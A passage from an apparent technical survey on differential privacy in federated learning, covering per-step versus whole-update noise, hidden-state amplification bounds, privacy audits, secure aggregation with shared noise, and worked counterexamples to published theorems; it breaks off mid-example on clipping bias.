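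The square root is a smaller saving than it appears, because the noise of the τ steps also accumulates in the update, by another factor of √τ. The main gain is that each step keeps its division by B. A second gain comes from keeping the batches secret. For the 10,000-record run, with 200 rounds of 50 steps and a total of 0.63-GDP, the noise per coordinate in each round's update is:

| Where the client adds noise | Noise in one update |
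|---|---|
| Once, to the finished update | 2,200η |
| At every step, ignoring the secrecy of the batches | 22η |
| At every step, counting the secrecy of the batches | 0.28η |

The whole update is at most 50η long before noise, so adding noise once would overwhelm it. Keeping batch membership secret could also reduce the first figure, but only by about 60%, because a record has a 39% chance of entering at least one of the 50 batches.

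The worst case is milder when the loss is strongly convex. Watkins and Arora prove that two runs of full-batch gradient descent from the same start then stay within 2/(mΛ) of each other, however many steps they take. Clients can get a similar effect for a non-convex loss by adding a penalty (α/2)‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the local model towards the server's model w₀. Sun and colleagues show that, if α is greater than L, one record changes a client's update by at most about 2C/α for any number of steps. However, a client that trains a neural network seldom knows L, and a penalty this strong keeps the local model close to w₀.

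When noise is added at every step, each additional step still uses more of the privacy budget. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* (2025) concludes that if the privacy budget fixes the total number of noisy steps, one local step per round always gives a more accurate model than several. But clients take several local steps so that they can communicate less often, and taking only one per round would lose that benefit.

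### When clipping the whole update is the right choice

A client can avoid the divergence problem by clipping the finished update to length S. Under substitution, the sensitivity is 2S, regardless of the number of steps, the optimiser or the loss. Because clipping happens after training, the client doesn't need a separate gradient for each record and can use batch normalisation.

The bound of 2S holds whether one record changes or all of them do, so whole-update clipping is the right method for client-level privacy, for instance when each phone holds one person's messages. *Towards the Flatter Landscape and Better Generalization in Federated Learning* (2023) uses it to provide client-level privacy.

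Clipping the whole update requires far too much noise for a hospital that wants to protect single patients from the server. Over 200 rounds at 0.63-GDP in total, the hospital would need to add noise of about 45S to every coordinate of its update, even though the whole update has norm at most S. With thousands of phones, the noise is tolerable if a trusted server adds it to the sum of their updates. For 10,000 phones in every round, the noise on the average update is 0.0045S per coordinate.

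### Where objective perturbation still competes

Objective perturbation suits a client that fits a logistic regression or another generalised linear model, has a small privacy budget and lacks public data for tuning. It can also save computation. Redberg and colleagues prove that their version reaches the best possible excess loss with on the order of m·ln m gradient evaluations, while the standard analysis of DP-SGD requires on the order of m². These are growth rates, and in practice DP-SGD runs use far fewer than m² evaluations.

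Adding noise to the objective is poorly suited to repeated federated rounds. A strongly convex loss has the same minimum wherever training starts, so a client that minimises its own loss gains nothing from receiving an updated shared model. The client could send a second minimiser computed with a new random linear term, but this would weaken the privacy guarantee and provide no new information about the data. The method is better suited to a single round, in which each client releases one model and the server averages them.

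Averaging the local minima once introduces a bias, because their average is generally not the minimum of the combined loss. Auddy and colleagues find that, even without privacy protection, this bias is small only if the number of clients is at most on the order of the square root of the total number of records. A dozen hospitals with 10,000 records each are well within that limit, since the square root of 120,000 is about 350, but ten thousand phones with 100 records each far exceed it, since the square root of one million is 1,000.

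## Whether hiding the local steps strengthens the guarantee

In the 10,000-record run of the earlier sections, the client sends the server one model after every 50 local steps. The accountant still counts the privacy loss from all 50 noisy gradients, as if the server had received each one. By post-processing, this total is a valid upper bound, but it may be too high. The server never sees the 49 models in between, and the noise added in later steps could mask a record's effect on earlier ones. Researchers call this the hidden-state setting, where the observer sees only the last model from a series of noisy steps. If hiding the intermediate models justified a tighter bound, clients could reach the same μ with less noise.

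### When later noise covers a record's trace

The simplest case is a linear loss, whose gradients do not depend on the model. Suppose a record enters only the first of the 50 batches. Adding or removing the record shifts the model by at most ηC/B, and the noise in that step has a standard deviation of ηzC/B, so μ = 1/z = 0.25 for an observer of the first step. The final model contains the same shift, but its noise has accumulated over all 50 steps and has a standard deviation √50 times as large. For an observer who sees only the final model, μ is therefore 0.035.

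If the record enters every batch, its total shift is 50 times as large, while the noise is still √50 times as large, so μ = √50 × 0.25 = 1.77. Composition gives the same μ, so the final model reveals as much about this record as all 50 steps together.

Random batches lie between these two cases. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) cites an exact result by Choquette-Choo and others: for linear losses, the final model is as private as one Gaussian release in which the record's shift is multiplied by the random number of batches that included the record. For the 10,000-record run under add/remove, the Gaussian approximation gives a total μ of 0.250 instead of 0.254. The reduction is small because noise with z = 4 already makes each step nearly uninformative. It is larger with weak noise, such as z = 0.5.

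Linear losses are smooth and convex, so no theorem that covers all smooth convex losses can prove a μ below 0.250 for this client if the server sees a model every 50 steps. Proving a smaller μ requires further conditions on the loss or an observer who sees less.

### Bounds that level off for convex losses

With other losses, the gradients of the remaining records depend on the model. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, list how a gradient step can change the distance between two models that differ because of one record, when both use the same batch and the same noise. A loss is L-smooth if its gradients at any two models differ by at most L times the distance between the models.

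- If the loss is smooth and convex and η is at most 2/L, the models never move further apart.
- If the loss also curves upwards by at least Λ in every direction and η is at most 1/L, the step multiplies their distance by at most 1 − ηΛ.
- If the loss is smooth but not convex, the step can multiply their distance by up to 1 + ηL.

Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta used the first property in 2018 to prove a result they called privacy amplification by iteration. They considered a single pass, in which the client uses each record once. Suppose the client adds noise k times, counting from the step that uses a given record. The proof splits the gap between the two models into k equal parts and masks each part with one noise draw. Each part contributes 1/k² of the original μ², so the total is 1/k of it and μ falls as 1/√k. Records in the last batch gain no extra protection, because for them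 k = 1.

When the client makes several passes, each new use of the record widens the gap again. Under strong convexity, every step also shrinks the gap left by earlier uses, and the two effects eventually balance. Ye and Shokri proved a bound of this kind in 2022 for random batches, extending work by Chourasia and others on full batches. Watkins and Arora describe the bound as approaching a plateau exponentially.

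A quadratic loss with one parameter and curvature h shows how long this takes. Let the client use all its records at every step, and let c = 1 − ηh. After N steps, the record has shifted the model by 1 + c + … + c^{N−1} times the shift of one step, and the noise variance is 1 + c² + … + c^{2(N−1)} times that of one step. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation of the noise and comparing the result with composition gives

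μ(last model)/μ(all steps) = √[(1 + c)(1 − c^N) / (N(1 − c)(1 + c^N))].

The table shows this ratio for two observers. The first starts afresh from a known model every 50 steps, as the server does.

| ηh | Observer sees a model every 50 steps | Observer sees only the model after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.04 |

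A record's gradient may point in the flattest direction, so the client has to use h = Λ. The first row shows the logistic regression from the previous section, with Λ = 0.01 and η = 0.01. In this case, hiding the steps barely changes the guarantee against either observer.

The case in the last row would help against the server. But since η can be at most 1/L, it requires a loss whose largest curvature is at most ten times its smallest. In the four regression datasets that Yu and colleagues measured, even the average curvature was at least 60 times the smallest.

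#### Convexity without strong convexity

Altschuler and Talwar dropped the strong convexity condition in 2022. They instead keep the model inside a region of diameter R by projecting it back whenever a step would take it outside. They use composition to bound the privacy loss from the last k steps. For the earlier steps, they take the worst case, in which two models trained on datasets differing in one record are a distance R apart, and use the noise from the last k steps to mask that difference.

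With full batches, one record opens a gap of at most a = 2ηC/m in each step, and the noise on each update has standard deviation ηs. In the version of the bound that Chien and Li give, the total Rényi loss is no more than that of a Gaussian release with

μ = (a√k + R/√k)/(ηs).

The best choice is k = R/a, which gives μ = 2√(aR)/(ηs) however long training continues. Composition gives a√N/(ηs), so the new bound is smaller only when N exceeds 4R/a, which equals 2Rm/(ηC). For a client with 10,000 records, η = 0.01, C = 1 and a region of diameter 1, this threshold is two million steps. Chien and Li use "burn-in" for the period before the bound levels off, and they list improving the bound during that period as an open problem.

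The convex bounds also require gradients to be bounded in norm without clipping. With clipping, a gradient step can move two models further apart, and Chien and Li leave this question open too. They cite concurrent work by Kong and Ribero that bounds how far apart a clipped step can move two models. Logistic regression with scaled inputs avoids the problem because it needs no clipping.

### Neural networks and the size of the constants

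Altschuler and Talwar asked whether the privacy loss could level off without convexity. Chien and Li proved that it can if the model stays in a bounded region and the gradient is Hölder continuous, meaning that the gradients at two models x and y differ by at most L‖x − y‖^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. λ = 1 gives ordinary smoothness. Smaller values of λ allow some training losses that are not smooth, such as one whose slope is the cube root of |x|.

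Their proof again hides an old gap behind later noise. For a non-convex loss, however, each step may enlarge whatever part of the gap remains. Spreading the gap over more steps therefore soon stops helping. For a smooth loss and full batches, this part of the bound can never fall below

μ = R·√((1 + ηL)² − 1)/(ηs).

With R = 1, L = 1, η = 0.01 and the running client's noise of s = 0.04, the formula gives μ = 354, which is no protection. Treating the final model as a single noisy release from the bounded region is even worse, giving μ = 2,500. But composition gives μ of about 0.5 after 10,000 full-batch steps with this noise, and would reach 354 only after about five billion steps.

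A diameter of 1 is also unrealistically small. In a network with a million parameters, the noise alone moves the model by about 2.8 within one round of 50 steps, so the client would constantly be projecting it back. A larger region raises the bound in proportion.

Many networks don't meet the continuity condition either. The common ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, makes the gradient jump where a value changes sign, so no finite L satisfies the condition there. Chien and Li estimated Hölder constants for a small two-layer network to show that the weaker condition can be useful, but they don't claim that neural networks satisfy it in general.

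### A loss that stores every step in the last model

Annamalai shows why some such condition is necessary by constructing a loss for which the final model alone reveals as much as the whole sequence of models. The best test for an observer who sees every step is to calculate how much more likely each noisy gradient sum would be with the target record in the dataset than without it, and then add up the logarithms of these ratios. Annamalai designed a gradient that makes the training procedure compute this total.

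The model has one parameter, with C = 1 and η = 1. The parameter's tens and higher digits hold the running total of the test, and its ones and decimal digits hold the newest noisy gradient sum. Suppose q = 0.1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the parameter is 130.9.

1. Rounding to the nearest ten separates the stored total, 130, from the newest noisy value, 0.9.
2. The logarithm for 0.9 is ln(0.1·e^{0.9−0.5} + 0.9) ≈ 0.048. Keeping two decimals and multiplying by 1,000 gives 50.
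3. The gradient adds 50 to the parameter and removes the old 0.9. The next value is therefore 180 plus fresh noise, plus 1 if the batch contains the target.

Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the gradient divides the required change of 49.1 equally among all the records in the batch. The total is far above the threshold of 1, but each record's share is tiny. Noise doesn't erase the total either, because a normal draw is almost never large enough to change its tens digit. The observer reads the completed test from the last model.

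Annamalai trained this model 10,000 times, including the target record in half of the runs. The dataset was very large, and every record was 0 except the target, which was 1. He used 100 steps with q = 0.1 and 1,024 steps with q = 0.01, at ε between 1 and 10. The measured ε matched the ε given by composition in every setting, although he computed no confidence intervals. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee a smaller ε for every loss function that DP-SGD accepts.

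The counterexample does not contradict Chien and Li's theorem, because rounding makes the gradient jump, which violates the theorem's condition. Replacing each jump with a steep ramp would satisfy the condition, but L would then be huge and the bound correspondingly weak. Annamalai leaves open whether losses used in practice behave like the constructed one.

### Audits that see only the last model

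Earlier audits of the final model, run on real networks, measured a much smaller ε than composition gives. This could mean either that composition overstates the privacy loss when the intermediate models are hidden or that the attacks were weak. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) investigated this with stronger attackers. They choose the inserted record's gradients directly, before training starts and without seeing any intermediate model, whereas the earlier attackers inserted a mislabelled record and checked the model's loss on it.

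The simplest attacker puts the full clipped length C into one randomly chosen parameter at every step, then checks how far that parameter has moved by the end. This works in a large network because the other records' gradients are spread over so many parameters that they hardly affect any single one. They have a larger effect on each parameter in a model with only 68, so there the attacker first simulates training and picks the parameter that moves least.

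Cebere and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 image classifiers and the small model, which predicts house prices, for 250 steps. When the attacker inserted a gradient at every step, the measured ε matched the value given by composition for the classifiers and nearly matched it for the small model. This resembles the linear example. They conclude that hiding the intermediate models does not help a record that the client uses at every step.

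When they inserted the gradient only every fifth or every twenty-fifth step and lengthened the training accordingly, the attack still did much better than the earlier ones, but it no longer reached the ε given by composition, because the noise from the steps in between hid part of the gradient's trace. This case is more relevant to the running client, in whose training a record enters one batch in a hundred on average.

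#### Batch size against noise

An attacker could do better if the other records amplified the target's effect on the model. Cebere and colleagues constructed a loss that does this in one dimension. The target's gradient enters only in the first step. After that, all B other gradients have full length C, and their common direction depends on which side of a threshold the model lies. The later steps therefore preserve the information about which side the first step put the model on.

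In a test of 25 steps with batches of 1 to 16, the last model revealed as much as the first step had when the batch was large enough relative to the noise, so hiding the later models gave no privacy amplification. When the batch was small relative to the noise, random draws sometimes carried the model back across the threshold, and the measured ε fell. It levelled off at a positive value, whereas for convex losses it falls towards zero.

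The gradients in a batch can add up to a norm of BC, while the noise on their sum has standard deviation zC. For the running client these are 100 and 4, so the sum can reach 25 standard deviations of the noise, and a loss of this kind would preserve the trace almost perfectly. Strong privacy usually goes with large batches, and for these, hiding the local steps does not improve the worst-case guarantee. Cebere and colleagues add that Annamalai's construction also assumes a large batch, so his conclusion misses the possible gain with small ones.

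When an audit finds a lower ε than composition gives, as it does for gradients inserted every 25 steps, a better theorem might exist, but a client can't claim the lower ε from the audit alone. Cebere and colleagues themselves doubt that one record in an ordinary network could both produce the chosen gradients and steer all the other records' gradients.

### Two federated bounds

All of these results concern one training run with one final model, but in federated learning the server sees the model after every round. Two papers nevertheless present bounds for federated training that level off as the number of rounds increases.

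Bastianello, Liu and Johansson (2024), in *Enhancing Privacy in Federated Learning through Local Training*, propose an algorithm called Fed-PLT. In each round, the client takes τ noisy gradient steps on its own loss plus a penalty that keeps the result near a reference point computed from the server's latest model. It starts from its own previous local model, which prevents the clients from drifting towards their separate solutions. If each step adds noise with standard deviation v√(2η), the Rényi loss at order α is at most

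(4αC²/(Λv²m²))·(1 − e^{−ΛηTτ/2}).

The second factor never exceeds 1, so Bastianello and colleagues conclude that the privacy loss stays below a constant and that a client can choose τ freely to save communication. Their proof requires smooth, strongly convex losses and a random starting model. With equal noise per step, their bound is smaller than the one from composition after about 3.2/(ηΛ) steps. Their test problem, a logistic regression with five parameters, uses a regularisation of 0.5, so this would take 64 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. For the client with η = 0.01 and Λ = 0.01, it takes 32,000 steps.

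The larger difficulty is that Bastianello and colleagues describe the guarantee as one for the final model, but their coordinator receives a message z from every participating client in every round. The client computes this message as z_new = z_old + 2(x − y), where x is its new local model and y is the model the coordinator sent. The coordinator knows every term except x, so it can solve for the client's local model after each round. A bound for the final model alone therefore does not limit what the coordinator learns.

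Sun and colleagues make no claim about the server. Their clients add noise once to each upload, and they analyse what an observer of the global model can learn, treating the protection of single uploads as a separate and simpler matter. Their theorem covers smooth non-convex losses without a bounded region, which would make it the most general of the levelling-off bounds. For a constant learning rate, it multiplies the μ of one round by

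√[(ρ + 1)(ρ^T − 1) / ((ρ − 1)(ρ^T + 1))], with ρ = (1 + ηL)^τ.

If ρ = 2, this factor never exceeds √3, or about 1.73, however many rounds follow.

A linear loss is a counterexample. It is L-smooth for every L, so it meets the theorem's smoothness condition, and adding a tiny ripple would make it formally non-convex. If one record's gradient has full length at every step, its effect on the global model grows as T, while the noise grows as √T. The true factor is therefore √T, which is 2 after four rounds and 10 after a hundred. The formula's value also falls as L rises, but a larger L admits more loss functions, so it cannot improve the worst case.

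The error seems to lie in the last optimisation. The method joins the two runs by a chain of mixtures whose weights must lie between 0 and 1, but the formula gives the minimum only if the first weight may exceed 1. With all weights in the allowed range, the minimum is √T, the same as composition. The bound for the second algorithm, which adds a penalty for moving away from the server's model, has the same form and fails for the same linear loss.

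Their bounds for falling learning rates are different. If the rate in round t is proportional to 1/t, the factor levels off at √2. Ordinary composition also levels off, at about 1.28, because one record's influence shrinks from round to round while the noise on each upload stays constant. For the same reason, later uploads consist more and more of noise.

Sun and colleagues also report attacks that stop improving. In one test with moderate noise, an attacker trying to pick out 10 target clients among 100 identified 20% to 40% of them at every checkpoint between 200 and 1,000 steps. The guarantee can keep weakening even while one attack's success rate stays steady.

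### What a hospital can use today

A hospital that trains a neural network and sends its model to the server every round should keep counting the privacy loss of every local step, because none of the bounds gives it a smaller μ. The bounds that assume a convex loss do not apply, and Chien and Li's bound is orders of magnitude larger than composition's at any realistic number of steps. A penalty stronger than L that pulls the local model towards the server's would make each step bring nearby models closer together, but it has the drawbacks described in the previous section.

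Hidden-state bounds are useful to a hospital that fits a regularised logistic regression and worries only about outsiders who receive the finished model. With Λ = 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, its settings would match the second row of the table above, where μ after 10,000 steps is less than half the value given by composition. To rely on this bound, the hospital has to trust the server and the other participants, since they all see a model in every round.

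*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the method to fine-tuning large language models without gradients. The client evaluates the loss at two nearby models and moves along the line between them, which saves memory. The privacy bound levels off as steps accumulate, and it improves when the client tries several perpendicular directions per step, an improvement that composition does not capture. The method still requires a smooth loss with limited slope and a bounded region. For convex losses, 10,000 records and a million parameters, the bound would level off after roughly ten million steps with one direction per step, ignoring constants.

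In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) object that existing bounds often need strong regularisation or leave their constants unspecified. They approximate the actual privacy loss of one pass of noisy SGD, but only for regularised linear regression, and part of their argument relies on a conjecture.

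*Mitigating Privacy-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Federated Learning via f-Differential Privacy* (2025) applies amplification by iteration to decentralised training. It uses a lemma that again assumes training steps bring nearby models closer together, which ordinary neural network training does not guarantee.

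## Sharing the noise among clients through secure aggregation

Hiding the local steps does not improve the privacy guarantee for a hospital that trains a neural network. Another option is to let the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. The noise from all the clients then protects each record, so each client may be able to add less.

### How the server learns only the sum

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol for summing clients' updates without revealing the individual updates to the server. In the best-known version, which Bonawitz and others published in 2017, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

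Suppose clients A, B and C hold 5, 7 and 2 and want to add them modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. A and B share the mask 31, A and C share 58, and B and C share 90.

- A sends 5 + 31 + 58 = 94.
- B sends 7 − 31 + 90 = 66.
- C sends 2 − 58 − 90 = −146, which is 54 modulo 100.

Each message looks like a random number between 0 and 99. The messages add up to 214, which is 14 modulo 100, and 14 is the sum of the three updates. In training, the clients do this for every parameter.

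If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their messages, its masks no longer cancel. Clients therefore give each other encrypted shares of the secrets used to generate their masks, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove a missing client's masks. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024) states that the server must recover the correct sum for the remaining clients, and that even a server that colludes with some clients must learn nothing about the others beyond that sum. Most protocols assume that at most half of the clients collude.

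### Dividing the noise

Suppose K clients each take one local step and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to their clipped gradient sums. The variances of independent noises add, so the noise on the total has variance Kσ² and standard deviation √K·σ. Adding or removing one record still changes only one client's sum, by at most C, so each client can divide its noise standard deviation by √K and keep the same guarantee for the total. With ten clients, each client's noise multiplier drops from z = 4 to 4/√10, or about 1.26.

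The smaller noise is enough only if the server sees nothing but the sum. Suppose the client from the 10,000-record run takes one local step per round, for 10,000 rounds, with z = 1.26. The client's records have 0.63-GDP under substitution, as before, against a server that sees only the sum of ten clients' updates. If the server sees the client's own updates, the limit formula gives about 4.6-GDP, which allows a detection rate above 99% at a 5% false alarm rate.

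Noble, Bellet and Dieuleveut (2021), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data*, give a rule for this loss. They set the noise to protect records from an outsider who sees only the averaged models. They find that ε towards the server is larger by a factor of √(K/l), where K is the number of clients and l is the share selected in each round, because the server sees each update separately and knows whom it selected. For 100 clients and l = 0.2, as in some of their experiments, the factor is about 22. The rule assumes strong noise. Secret batches protect records less when the noise is weak, so the client in the running example loses more than the factor of √10 that the rule gives.

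The saving of √K also assumes that all clients have equal weight. Heikkilä shows that when clients scale their updates differently, the largest scale determines the sensitivity. Suppose one large hospital has half the weight in the average and nine clinics share the other half equally. If all ten add the same amount of noise to their own average gradients, the total noise protecting a patient of the large hospital is only 5% more than the hospital's own noise. For a clinic's patient, it is about 9.5 times the clinic's own noise.

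### Clients that collude or drop out

Every client knows its own noise and can subtract it from the total. Heikkilä points out that if the clients are curious but do not cooperate, the other K − 1 noises must provide the full guarantee. If c clients pass their noise values to the server and d others drop out, only K − c − d noises remain, and each client needs a multiplier of z/√(K − c − d). For ten clients and a total of z = 4:

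| Noises that are missing or known to the attacker | Noise multiplier for each client |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.51 |
| 5 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 4 |

Allowing for one curious client requires only 5% more noise. In the last row, a client relies on no other client's noise, so sharing does not reduce the noise it must add. The clients must choose how many clients to allow for in advance, because a client that has already sent its update cannot add noise when another drops out.

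Clients can also hide their updates with Gaussian noise instead of cryptographic masks. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) analyses a method in which each pair of clients shares a noise value that cancels in the sum, and each client adds smaller independent noise that stays in the sum. Colluding clients reveal the values they share with others. The paper's covariance formula implies that, with h honest clients, strong pairwise noise reduces the required independent noise by a factor of nearly √h, much as secure aggregation would.

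### Heikkilä's theorem for several local steps

With client-level protection, clients can share the noise after any number of local steps, because each client clips its finished update and then adds its share. Record-level protection is harder because one record can change all of its client's later gradients.

If the clients communicate after every step, ordinary composition applies. The server receives the noisy sum of the gradients, and all clients continue from a model computed from that sum. With several local steps, however, each client continues from its own noisy gradient, which the server never receives. Heikkilä describes a resulting choice between a single local step with shared noise and several steps with full local noise, and his theorem is meant to remove that choice.

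The theorem applies to K clients with separate datasets, the same learning rate γ and τ local steps each. It requires the sum of the clients' noisy gradients at every step to be at least as private as some reference mechanism. For Gaussian noise, the reference mechanism is a single release with the clients' combined noise variance. Under this condition, the sum of the finished updates is at least as private as τ composed releases of the reference mechanism. The noise each client needs would then fall as 1/√K for any number of local steps.

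The proof is short:

1. The sum of the updates is −γ times the sum of all noisy gradients, over all clients and all steps.
2. Each noisy gradient depends on the client's records and on an auxiliary value, the client's current local model. Each step is private for any auxiliary value, so the proof concludes that these values do not affect the guarantee and leaves them out.
3. Addition can be done in any order. The total is therefore a function of τ sums, one for each step, and by post-processing it is at least as private as all of these sums together.
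4. At each step, the reference mechanism covers the sum over clients, and a standard composition theorem covers the τ steps.

Noble and colleagues had used the same reasoning for Gaussian noise, and Heikkilä presents his theorem as extending it to other kinds of noise. He also notes that Truex and others scaled noise this way in 2019 without a sufficient proof.

### Where the proof fails

The second step of the proof is wrong. A computation that is private for any fixed auxiliary value protects a record when that value does not depend on the record, or when the observer already knows the value. Here the auxiliary value is the local model, which depends on the record. Only the client's own noise masks this dependence, and that noise is √K times smaller than the total noise.

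A two-step example in which ten clients estimate a median shows the consequence. The model is one number w, and a record with value y has the loss |w − y|, so its gradient is +1 if w is above y and −1 if w is below. The clients use all their records in both steps, with C = 1, a learning rate of 1 and division by 100. Each client has a noise multiplier of 1.26, which gives a combined noise multiplier of 4. One client holds 100 records with the value 0 and may also hold the target record, which has the value −10. The other nine clients each hold 100 records with the value −10. Training starts at w = 1.0208.

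- In the first step, the client's 100 ordinary records move its model down to 0.0208. The target, if present, moves it down by another 0.01, and the noise shifts it by about 0.013 in either direction. The model ends up below 0 in 5% of runs without the target and 19.7% of runs with it.
- In the second step, the 100 ordinary gradients are all +1 if the model is above 0 and all −1 if it is below.
- Over both steps, these records contribute either 200 or 0 to the total. The other clients contribute a known 1,800, and the combined noise has a standard deviation of only 5.7. The server can therefore tell which case occurred.

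The theorem gives 0.35-GDP under add/remove for two steps with z = 4, which limits detection to 9.8% at a 5% false alarm rate. The server in this example detects the target 19.7% of the time. If 100 clients share the same total noise and training starts slightly lower, the server detects the target 80% of the time, but the theorem's limit is still 9.8%.

#### Noise that other clients cancel

The theorem also fails for linear regression with one parameter, so the failure doesn't depend on the sudden change in the median's gradient. A record with input x and outcome y has the gradient x(xw − y). Suppose nine clients hold only records with x = 1 and y = 0, and start at w = 0 with a learning rate of 1. When noise moves a client's model away from 0, the next gradient moves it back to 0, so after 50 steps the client's update contains only the noise from the last step.

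The tenth client's ordinary records have x = 0, so their gradients are always zero and its noise accumulates. It may also hold a target record with x = 1 and such an extreme outcome that its clipped gradient is 1 at every step. The target then shifts the total by 50. The theorem counts 500 noise draws, but only 59 remain, 50 from the tenth client and one from each of the others. With a multiplier of 1.26 per client, the results are:

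| Basis of the guarantee | μ after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Heikkilä's theorem | 1.77 |
| What the sum reveals in this example | 5.15 |
| Composition, if the server saw every noisy gradient | 5.59 |

In this case, secure aggregation gives the target almost no extra protection.

The theorem therefore needs a further assumption. It holds if gradients do not depend on the model, as with linear losses. It also holds if all losses are quadratic with the same curvature and clipping has no effect, because every step then shrinks the record's influence on the model and all clients' noise by the same factor. Neural networks satisfy neither condition.

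Strong convexity alone is not enough. Auddy and colleagues use it to prove a similar result for outsiders who see only the averaged models: if each client has μ-GDP towards the server, its records have μ/√K-GDP towards an outsider. For several local steps, they also assume that each step brings any two models closer together by at least a fixed factor. Their proof uses this factor to calculate how much noise survives each step, but the factor gives only an upper bound, and a privacy guarantee requires a lower bound. For example, if ten clients with quadratic losses each take ten local steps, and each step shrinks past changes by 10% at the target's client and by 40% at the others, the assumption holds but the true μ can be 1.5 times their bound.

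Heikkilä's paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, according to the reference list of *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (2025). There seems to be no later preprint correcting or responding to the proof.

A hospital that takes several local steps per round should therefore calculate its guarantee from its own noise alone. This guarantee holds by post-processing, whatever the server receives. The hospitals would have to aggregate after every step to use the smaller shared noise safely.

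### The experiments

Heikkilä compared one local step per round with one local epoch, at the same nominal ε and the same number of rounds:

| Data | Model | Clients | Rounds | Steps in a local epoch | Gain in accuracy over one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | Small convolutional network | 10 | 20 | About 11 | About 16 points |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Linear classifier on features from a pre-trained network | 10 | 10 to 160 | About 19 | About 4 points |
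| ACS Income (US census survey) | Logistic model | 51 | 10 | About 20 | About 4 points |

The first two datasets were divided at random, so all clients had similar data. In the third, each client was a US state or Puerto Rico, so clients differed in size and population, but longer local training still helped. On CIFAR-10, training with one local step took roughly ten times as many rounds to reach similar accuracy.

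These results show that clients with few rounds available can benefit greatly from local steps, but the stated ε may not hold for the longer local training because its accounting depends on the theorem. The ε for one local step is sound, so the comparison favours the longer training by an unknown amount. The experiments also assumed a trusted aggregator instead of running a cryptographic protocol, and the reported ε leaves out the privacy loss from tuning.

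Heikkilä also calculated the privacy guarantee when organisations train separately and average their models once. If each of ten models has ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the average has ε = 0.64 after one local step. The theorem gives ε = 1.03 after five epochs, but this value is not established. For the longer training, an organisation can still rely on its own ε = 5.

### Why the noise has to be discrete

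Secure aggregation works with whole numbers modulo some fixed number, because otherwise a mask could not make every possible message equally likely. Gaussian noise takes continuous values, so clients instead scale and round their values to whole numbers and add whole-number noise. Rounding can make a clipped gradient slightly longer, so the sensitivity calculation has to allow for this.

Discrete Gaussian noise takes only whole-number values, each with probability proportional to the height of the bell curve at that number. Its drawback is that the sum of several draws is not exactly discrete Gaussian. Heikkilä notes that the sum is close enough for many practical settings, but the privacy accounting has to include the difference.

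Skellam noise is the difference between two independent Poisson counts. The sum of independent Skellam draws is also a Skellam draw, so clients can divide the noise among themselves exactly. Heikkilä used Skellam noise in all his experiments.

The modulus must be large enough to hold the sum of all the noisy updates, or the sum wraps around and the server decodes a wrong value. Methods that compress single gradients to a few bits therefore save little when clients send whole model updates. Heikkilä used 32-bit values, which provide no compression.

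### Why a sum without added noise is not enough

Differential privacy has to protect every record, including unusual ones, so a bound on the average information leaked is not enough to let clients do without added noise. Each client's batches are random, so its update could hide the others' to some extent. Zhang and colleagues cite a bound from earlier work on the average information that the sum reveals about one client's data, which is roughly inversely proportional to the number of clients.

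They give an example with four clients in which the last quarter of the entries is zero in the first three clients' updates but not in the fourth's. The sum then reveals that part of the fourth client's update exactly, so a change to one of its records that affects those entries is visible. For a finite ε, the combined updates of the other clients must be able to vary in every direction in which one record can change the sum. If their randomness were Gaussian and varied in all directions, it would give differential privacy, with a strength that depends on the direction of least variation.

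Zhang and colleagues conclude that large neural networks almost never meet this condition. Ten clients with 10,000 records each have 100,000 gradients in total, which can span at most 100,000 directions. In a model with a million parameters, that leaves at least 900,000 directions in which their batches cause no variation. A new record whose gradient points partly in one of these directions would stand out in the sum. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the natural variation to reduce the added noise, but the clients still have to add some.

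## What the noise costs in accuracy

Clients need the added noise to protect individual records, so they have to accept some loss of accuracy. Accuracy also falls because clipping distorts the average gradient, random batches add error, and clients with different data move the shared model in different directions. Reducing one source of error can increase another, so it matters which is largest.

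Malekmohammadi, Yu and Cao (2024), in *Noise-Aware Algorithm for Heterogeneous Differentially Private Federated Learning*, calculate the random part of the error. If clipping shortens every gradient in the batch, the variance of the noisy average gradient, added up over all parameters, is

(C² − ‖G‖²)/B + p·C²z²/B²,

where p is the number of parameters and G is the expected clipped gradient. The first term comes from the random batch and the second from the Gaussian noise. For the client with B = 100, C = 1 and z = 4, the batch contributes at most 0.01. The noise contributes 0.16 in a model with 100 parameters and 1,600 in a model with a million.

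Both terms shrink when the server averages over many clients. *Optimal Strategies for Federated Learning Maintaining Client Privacy* therefore argues that, for a fixed privacy budget, the shared model approaches its non-private counterpart as the number of clients grows. However, averaging does not remove errors that all clients share, such as those that clipping can cause.

### Choosing the clipping threshold

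Clipping biases the model when the long gradients point in a different direction from the rest. Suppose the model is a single number w that estimates how many days a patient spent in hospital last year. Nine patients in ten spent none and one in ten spent 10 days, so the average is 1. With the loss ½(w − y)² for a patient who spent y days, the gradient is w − y. At w = 1, the gradient is 1 for nine patients in ten and −9 for the other one, so the gradients average to zero.

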